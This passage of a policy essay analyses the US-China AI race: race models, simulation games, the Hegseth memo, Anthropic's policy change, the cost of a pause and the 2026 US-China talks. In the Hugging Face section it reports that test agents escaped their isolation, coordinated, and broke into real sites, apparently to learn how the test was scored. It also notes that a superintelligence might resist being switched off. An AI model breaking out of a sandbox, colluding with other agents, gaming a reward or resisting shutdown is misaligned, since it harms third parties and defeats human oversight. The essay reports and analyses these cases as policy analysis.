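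For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 (µ measures how much skill counts), the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. Ignorance helps because a team that can't tell how close the race is has to choose one level of safety for all situations, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind it will cut back on safety. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, knowing only one's own capability can be riskier than knowing everyone's. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capabilities, 67 percent if they know everyone's, and still lowest, at 50 percent, if they know none.

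In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Developers now know much more about one another, because anyone can test an AI model once it is on sale, and CAISI and Epoch AI publish estimates of the American lead. If the 2013 model of the race is right, even an accurate headline about the gap shrinking to 3 percent slightly increases the danger.

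Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more mixed conclusion with a later model. They found that a race becomes more dangerous if the competitors learn that they are close together, but safer if they learn that they are far apart and have no need to hurry. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to decide who wins.

The size of the prize also affects how much risk each side will take. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon that analyzes the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. A key issue for Rendall and colleagues is whether the winner could turn its lead into a decisive advantage. If spies and imitators can erase a lead within months, a side that falls behind loses little,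 so it has less reason to take risks.

Extra teams also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. With enmity and µ both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Several of the leading laboratories are American, which the framing of a race between two countries leaves out. In the model, these laboratories would push one another to cut corners even if China dropped out.

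Nobody can use these percentages to estimate the chance of a real disaster, because there is no way to convert a lead of six to nine months into a value of Δ. The model also leaves out the commercial incentives for safety. A developer can lose customers over a small accident, and an AI system that reliably does what people ask is a better product. The model is mainly useful for showing which changes would raise or lower the risk if the first powerful AI does bring a very large prize.

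### Acting out the race

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe how people behaved in a simulated AI race. In their game, Intelligence Rising, participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform the world. The paper covers 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what they had seen.

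The players who ran technology companies generally raced one another. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority inside their companies. Companies tended to side with their own country's government. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time. When one bloc was clearly going to win, the other often used military force to stop the leading bloc from using its AI.

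The facilitators became much more worried about war between the two countries as a result. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a guarantee lowers enmity because it makes losing less bad.

The games are weak evidence about the race framing because all of them were designed as races. The game's creators also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players had reason to expect a dangerous contest. To measure the framing's effect, someone would have to run the same game with all the groups but leave the race out of the briefing for half of them. It is also unclear how well the players imitated real leaders. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from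 the other, and their portrayals of Chinese leaders may have been no better. Their decisions as company managers are easier to believe because they required less guessing about a foreign government.

### Hegseth and "imperfect alignment"

In a memo he signed on January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth stated that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The memo sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department.

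Hegseth cites the race as his reason for ordering the department to move faster. The department must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with rules on contracts and hiring. He also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said that barriers in areas such as testing and evaluation would now count as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

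In a debate summarized in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team defended similar reasoning, arguing that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. An army can lose soldiers while it waits for better equipment, but Hegseth compares the risks of delay and imperfect alignment without estimating either, and he doesn't explain how imperfect the alignment may be. A chatbot that writes misleading supply reports and a program that picks the wrong target are both imperfectly aligned, but few commanders would accept the second as readily as the first.

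Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for now measuring success by the speed of adoption rather than by reliability. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also orders officials to measure how much AI contributes to missions. Trump's memo on AI and national security is more demanding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it makes safety assurance part of suppliers' contracts and requires AI that is reliable, holds up in unexpected conditions and follows the commander's intent. Officials will sometimes be unable to meet that standard within Hegseth's deadline of 30 days after a model's release, and will then have to choose which memo to follow.

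Hegseth's memo is one of the clearest cases of someone accepting danger because he believes he is in a race, but the connection with China is looser. He never names the country, referring only to adversaries, and he writes that American companies' rapid innovation is fueling the race. He also objects to bureaucracy in general. The Daily Signal's *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy* reports that he abolished three of the department's innovation groups in the speech in which he contrasted its "peacetime science fair" with its potential adversaries' "wartime arms race". He might therefore have cut back on testing anyway. So far the memo is evidence of a greater willingness to take risks, and outsiders would find it hard to learn of any resulting accident because some of the projects it speeds up are classified.

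### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow these stricter measures on its own.

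Anthropic describes its main reason for easing its safety restrictions as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

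The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also cuts safety so that a less careful rival won't win. But in the two-team example above, where the lead is small and enmity is high, a leader that refuses to race makes a disaster less likely, because the follower gives up no more safety than it needs to get ahead. When the lead is wider and enmity is lower, refusing to race can make a disaster more likely. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.4, it would raise the chance from 25 to 30 percent. Anthropic's argument is better suited to a contest with many developers, in which the others might keep cutting safety to beat one another after Anthropic stopped. The company concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

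In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) doesn't mention China. Some of the reasons it gives are technical. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that they are safe, but the results don't prove that they are dangerous either. By the time longer laboratory studies produce results, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also doubts that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to a RAND report it cites, protecting against the most capable hackers is currently impossible.

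To the extent that the race framing helped to prevent federal rules, it made a promise to pause harder to keep, because such rules could have bound all American developers at once. Anthropic writes that policymakers have shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth and that discussions of safety have made little headway in the federal government. Commercial competition still explains the difficulty more directly, since Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, are American.

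Anthropic's policy change did not necessarily make an accident more likely. The company now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. But the new policy is easy to change, and Anthropic had revised it four more times by July 8. The old promise would have protected better if the company had kept it when a pause became expensive, but that situation never arose.

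### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

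Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. Its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that the company had configured wrongly, the earliest of them in April, according to the news agency Anadolu.

In both cases the tests did the damage, whereas critics of racing expect harm from too little testing. The immediate cause was that people set up a test badly or trusted a barrier that didn't hold. They may have made these mistakes because they were in a hurry. American laboratories put one another under pressure to release models every few weeks, and an engineer with another month might have checked whether the agents could reach the internet. Blaming rivalry with China would require more specific evidence, such as a manager refusing extra time because DeepSeek was about to release something. Without such evidence, competition among American companies is the simpler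 explanation for any haste.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, even though the delay could only help its competitors in the US and China. The pause is some evidence that racing companies can stop.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The officials who introduced the Action Plan compared their effort to the space race, in which both sides had fatal accidents within three months of each other. On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the Apollo 1 capsule when it caught fire. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and the hatch opened inward, so they couldn't get out in time. President Kennedy had set a goal of reaching the moon by the end of the decade, and NASA was working to a tight schedule. But NASA also made mistakes that people make even when they have plenty of time. It kept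 using pure oxygen, which hadn't led to a fire in its earlier capsules, and it didn't class the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

Political pressure had more to do with the Soviet accident. By April 1967 the Soviet Union hadn't sent anyone into space for two years, while the United States had flown ten crews in its Gemini program. Three attempts to fly the new Soyuz spacecraft uncrewed had gone seriously wrong. Soviet leaders wanted a success, and Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on April 23. The craft malfunctioned in orbit, and he died the next day when its main parachute failed to open. Another test flight might have revealed the fault, though the earlier ones had not.

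NASA was not racing anyone when seven astronauts died on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and seven more on Columbia in 2003. The commission that investigated Challenger found that pressure to meet an ambitious flight schedule contributed to the accident. That pressure came largely from NASA's own promises about how often the shuttle would fly. Deadlines seem to be dangerous whether they come from a foreign rival or a budget, and AI companies would have them even without China because they have investors to satisfy.

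Both countries also slowed down after the accidents of 1967. The Soviet Union didn't fly another crew for 18 months and the United States waited until October 1968, even though each knew the other might reach the moon first. NASA used the time to redesign the capsule, giving it a hatch that opened outward, and still reached the moon first. A visible accident can make a delay acceptable even during a race, as long as people are left to investigate it and can find out what went wrong.

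### Three risks of a race to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues are most concerned about an accident from which nobody could recover. They argue that a race to superintelligence would carry three risks: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. The first risk arises because at most one country can come first, and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States.

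A race could make war more likely by speeding up the automation of weapons, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that thought it was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government might also attack first if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence.

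Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon also argues that simple countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger.

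The argument about losing control starts from the claim that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would leave less time for alignment research and divert people and money from it. It would also encourage secrecy, so the public would know less about the risks. With many developers, the least cautious could decide the outcome for everyone. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal.

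How much this should worry people depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree about that. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI might not be superintelligent or succeed in getting power, so this isn't an estimate of how likely people are to lose control. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

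All three risks come from racing, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China have begun a race to superintelligence. They note that even Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing, since it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. They think the main danger of the race framing is that it could goad Beijing into a race. The risk of war depends heavily on whether Beijing races, but the risk of losing control depends on it much less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could neglect alignment while racing one another, whatever Beijing did.

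## Would an American lead buy time for safety?

Some people who worry about losing control of AI still want the United States to race, because they think a country that is far ahead can slow down when it matters most. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, made this case in his essay *Situational Awareness*, which has a section headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety".

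Aschenbrenner expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks people can probably learn to control superintelligent systems, but that things could easily go wrong while AI is changing so fast. A country two months ahead of its rival would have to rush through that year, whereas one with a two-year lead could pause while its engineers caught up. It could also offer its rivals a share of the benefits for giving up the race, much as in Amodei's entente strategy.

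Another argument is that developers should hurry now so that they can go slowly later. Researchers may learn most about controlling powerful AI by studying powerful AI, and the most capable models may be able to do some of the research themselves. If so, a month's pause shortly before superintelligence is worth more than a month's pause today. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reasoning before arguing that no country should race.

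In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to keep the American lead but start slowing AI development now. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He insists that China must not overtake the democracies in the meantime, so he wants restrictions on selling it chips and chip-making machines, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation.

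Both men's arguments hold only if the lead is long enough for useful safety work and the leader is willing to use it for that. Rivals must also neither steal the models nor attack, and the winner must deserve to be trusted with the result.

### What a pause costs

Suppose the United States is four months ahead, at the low end of recent estimates, and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If American companies then stop completely for a while and Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead shrinks by a month for every month of the pause.

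But Chinese companies learn from American models, and a pause would give them less to learn from. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as a reason for the United States to slow down even without an international agreement. The benefit depends on when the copying stops helping, since a company four months behind can keep learning from existing American models until it catches up. The table below shows where the United States would stand at the end of the pause, in months of normal progress. Two columns assume, for illustration only, that half of Chinese companies' speed comes from copying.

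| Pause | China keeps its pace | China drops to half speed after catching up | China can only copy | China drops to half speed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 ahead | 2 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead |
| 4 months | Level | Level | Level | 2 ahead |
| 12 months | 8 behind | 4 behind | Level | 2 behind |

How much China depends on copying makes no difference in a pause of up to four months, unless American companies also block the copying, for example by stopping distillation. In a longer pause it matters a great deal. Chinese companies develop methods of their own, so a twelve-month pause would probably put them ahead. If they could only copy, they would never get ahead, and the United States could pause for as long as it liked and lose only its lead.

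Amodei is asking for slower progress, not a complete stop, but slowing down doesn't increase the total delay that a lead allows. With a four-month lead, American companies could stop for four months or work at half speed for eight before a rival that keeps its pace catches up. Either way, they would reach a given capability four months later than planned. Most estimates put the lead at six to nine months, which is still shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. IFP's estimate that American computing power alone is worth about 13 months suggests that stopping distillation could allow a year's delay. Amodei's plan therefore depends on his conditions on chips and theft. Without them, it would need China's agreement almost immediately.

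In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a four-month pause would extend the year between AGI and superintelligence to 16 months. Automated researchers might get a lot done in that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it would be enough, because aligning AI with its makers' intentions addresses only one of the catastrophic risks they describe. Others include a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, misuse by whoever controls it, and a gradual handover of decisions from people to machines. Addressing these requires laws and treaties, and more capable AI wouldn't make legislatures deliberate much faster.

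They also point out that racing leaves less time for safety research before any pause begins. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. If racing lets American companies make four years of progress in two, safety researchers lose two years, and the pause gives back only as much time as the lead allows.

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival, and export controls do this without reducing the time American safety researchers have. So the safety argument supports keeping chips from China better than it supports speeding up American companies.

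### September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to build the capacity to slow down automated AI research through international coordination, but did not ask anyone to use that capacity. IFP breaks the letter into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow it down is a good way to address them.

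Amodei went further in September, writing that AI systems had started helping to build their successors. He took the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning. He thought that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents behaving the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He concedes that parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

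Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Letting in evaluators takes a company little time, so Altman's promise is weak evidence that he would give up part of a lead.

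President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both rejected a slowdown, citing China. This weakens the argument that a lead would allow time for safety, because much of what that argument requires was already in place. The United States was ahead, a real attack had served as a warning, and the heads of the leading companies were asking for time. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western dominance, but Trump treated the same lead as a reason to keep going.

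Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that September was too early, since he wanted to use the lead at the critical moment, and that a president who sees a much more dangerous system may decide differently. They may be right, but if the winner takes everything, the lead will also look more valuable and harder to give up as superintelligence gets closer. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected governments to treat AI as a security matter, but Washington has loosened some export controls and made commercial deals.

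Companies have been somewhat more willing to wait. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though he is describing his own company. But a company that slows down alone gives up only its lead over other companies. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI carries on, the United States is as far ahead of China as before and no safer, unless OpenAI is more careful than Anthropic. The United States can use its lead for safety only if the companies slow down together, which is why Trump's refusal matters so much.

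China's response raises doubts about bargaining from strength. In a passage Alberto quotes, the *Global Times*, a newspaper the Communist Party controls, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper is often more combative than Chinese diplomats, and Beijing agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents the same month. Still, Amodei did propose keeping chips from China while the democracies developed AI more slowly. An American can reasonably see this as making a slowdown safe, and a Chinese reader can reasonably see it as containment.

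In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI legislation and listed the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. He also noted Amodei's admission that a company can set an example on safety from second place, which weakens the argument that a careful company has to be first.

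The same month, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad for other reasons. This created a binding rule that slows China, while Amodei was still asking for a law that would cover American companies.

### Stealing the models or striking first

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country with a large lead faces a dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal its research and its models' weights, China will keep up and there will be no lead to use for safety. If they can't, Chinese leaders may see that they are about to lose permanently and attack American data centers or chip factories while they still can.

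They consider three ways the United States might gain a long lead without China attacking, but each has a problem. China might fail to realize how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard for a project that needs so much electricity, construction and staff. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that it didn't need to attack, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

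Theft is the more immediate problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally rank at level two or three, while stopping a major state's top-priority operation requires level five. Aschenbrenner, too, wrote that the laboratories were handing China the secrets of AGI "on a silver platter" and wanted them locked down. Katzke and Futerman reply that extreme security might drive away talented researchers, and that gathering the work in a few guarded places would make it easier to destroy.

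Theft might not erase the whole lead. A thief gets the model that exists on the day of the theft, and needs chips to run it and skilled people to improve it. China has the people but not enough chips, so export controls would limit what it gained.

Nuclear weapons on both sides make an attack less likely, but Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might use conventional or cyber weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even in wars involving states with strong hackers, few cyberattacks have had a very large impact.

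Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a policy based on this threat. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, as they call it, each side would sabotage any project of the other's that came close to superintelligence, so neither would start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the policy might buy some time. But as defenses against hacking improved, missiles could become the only credible threat left, and better algorithms would eventually let a country build superintelligence without a data center large enough to find and bomb.

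All this assumes that the first superintelligence would make its owner dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that dominance would require a large gap in capability. A very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but not one whose models were only a few months behind. If they are right, a country that uses a short lead to work on safety risks much less than Aschenbrenner fears. An intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a large gap, but that is also when people would be most likely to lose control of AI.

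### Whether a rational country would hold back

Supporters of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of that view, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They change two of these numbers. Because a race is so dangerous, they lower the result of both racing from 2 to 1. Because dominance is doubtful, they lower the lone racer's reward from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice. But in their revised table, racing still earns the same as restraint if the rival holds back and more if the rival races, so even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back favors racing.

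Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and that agreements and deterrence can reduce the danger further. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise objects that the story told in *Situational Awareness* is self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on the United States being able to influence what China does. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic, but many advocates of racing believe it is close to the truth about China.

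Restraint looks much better in Katzke and Futerman's example, where each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p points on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. They call this a trust dilemma, since each country wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

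The two papers differ mainly in how they rate the outcome where one country races and wins while the other holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate winning alone as highly as mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman rate it a fifth as highly, because they think the winner might still suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy would rate winning alone above mutual restraint, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. None of these numbers was measured, and the disagreement about racing depends largely on how dangerous it would be to win.

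Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) have since used a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper's support for *Against racing to AGI* is not fully independent, because Leonard Dung worked on both.

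### Trusting the winner

A lead helps safety only if whoever holds it uses it well. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China, provided that America stays a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. The few people in control of a superintelligence, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and could stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman want an AI to be able to refuse an illegal order, as soldiers can. But working out which principles it should put above its operators' instructions takes time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

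In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why Americans assume they would control an AI powerful enough to settle every other contest between nations.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a more immediate worry about whether AI companies should regulate themselves at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed now would tend to leave it in first place. That is a reason for governments to set the limits, but it doesn't make the limits a bad idea. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse.

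Amodei's evaluators would partly address this distrust, because they could report a company that skipped its own tests. But they would have no say in how a government used the finished system, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance suggests that officials would resist giving anyone outside the government such a say.

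## Does the race framing prevent cooperation with China?

A pause longer than the American lead would need China's agreement, which critics say the race framing makes harder to get. If only one side can win, anything that helps the other is a loss, so an American who discusses AI safety with Chinese officials can look naive or disloyal. An offer to slow down can look like a trick, since the leader might want to preserve its lead and the follower might want time to catch up. In both countries, people who argue for caution lose influence if their colleagues can point to a rival that has promised to dominate them.

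Each problem has examples. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders came under attack for holding a panel on AI with Chinese scientists. He went ahead anyway, but he has been in Congress since 1991, and the same criticism might put off a newer member. The *Global Times* took Amodei's plan for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. The Chinese participant who spoke to Samm Sacks in Shanghai thought the Action Plan had undercut advocates of safety in China. None of these incidents shows that a meeting or an agreement failed because of how Americans talk about AI, and the diplomatic record is a better test of that.

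### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, the United States and China joined more than two dozen other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most advanced AI could pose serious risks through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations, and in May officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, and there was no second round before Biden left office. But in November 2024 he and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

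Biden's officials secured some cooperation from China while trying to keep as large a lead as possible. They tightened the chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley meeting, and China still signed the declaration.

Some of the setbacks in that period had little to do with AI. China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. It also did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the pledges for companies (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

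The Paris summit of February 2025 is better evidence against the framing. China and 60 other countries and blocs signed its declaration, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". He was using the idea of a race to dismiss safety, the subject of the earlier summits. However, Britain also refused to sign, and it wasn't trying to beat China. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal with the harder questions of national security.

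That July, the two governments published rival plans three days apart. The Action Plan directed American agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, while Premier Li Qiang called for countries to govern AI together. In September, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, describes this as a reversal of the two countries' positions two years earlier. The race framing may have contributed to the reversal, but the Trump administration disliked international organizations in general. On its first day, it had announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, a body unrelated to the AI race with China.

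Li also wrote that the US and China had not agreed on a framework for AI cooperation since Trump met Xi in October 2025, and might not do so during this administration. The two governments announced one in September 2026.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The US and China held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

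On September 25 the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council published almost the same text a day later, but with "AI" wherever the White House had written "SI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

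Fear seems to have done more than goodwill to bring this about. Eleven days before the announcement, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company also admitted that its agents had hacked an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

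The White House promised another exchange by November. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on November 19, during an hour-long meeting at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference that day, then added that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

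The military agreement is hard to assess because, according to VOA, it appears in no written statement from the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on Centrum.cz. The article also raises the question of whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

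The incident channel also lacks details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out what the November talks could settle. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time for such specifics in September. Officials set the next formal dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It isn't clear whether that session took place, so the known results of the November exchange are one spoken understanding about military AI and a general promise to keep talking.

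### Agreements that cost neither side its place

The 2026 talks refute the strongest version of the critics' claim, which is that governments can't cooperate while they talk about winning. Trump repeated his slogan a day after meeting Xi and apparently saw no contradiction. Bessent said on CNBC that the United States must stay ahead and that Chinese models were dangerous, but that keeping people in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". His department helped write the rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Commerce Department issued that rule three days before the summit, but the summit still took place.

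Trump's belief that America is winning may have made the talks easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence "gives him more leeway" to approve them. The race framing also reduces AI to a contest between two countries, which suits a president who likes to deal with Xi in person. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" while agreeing with Xi on guardrails. Since 2025, the United States has likewise refused agreements among many countries and accepted a few with China alone.

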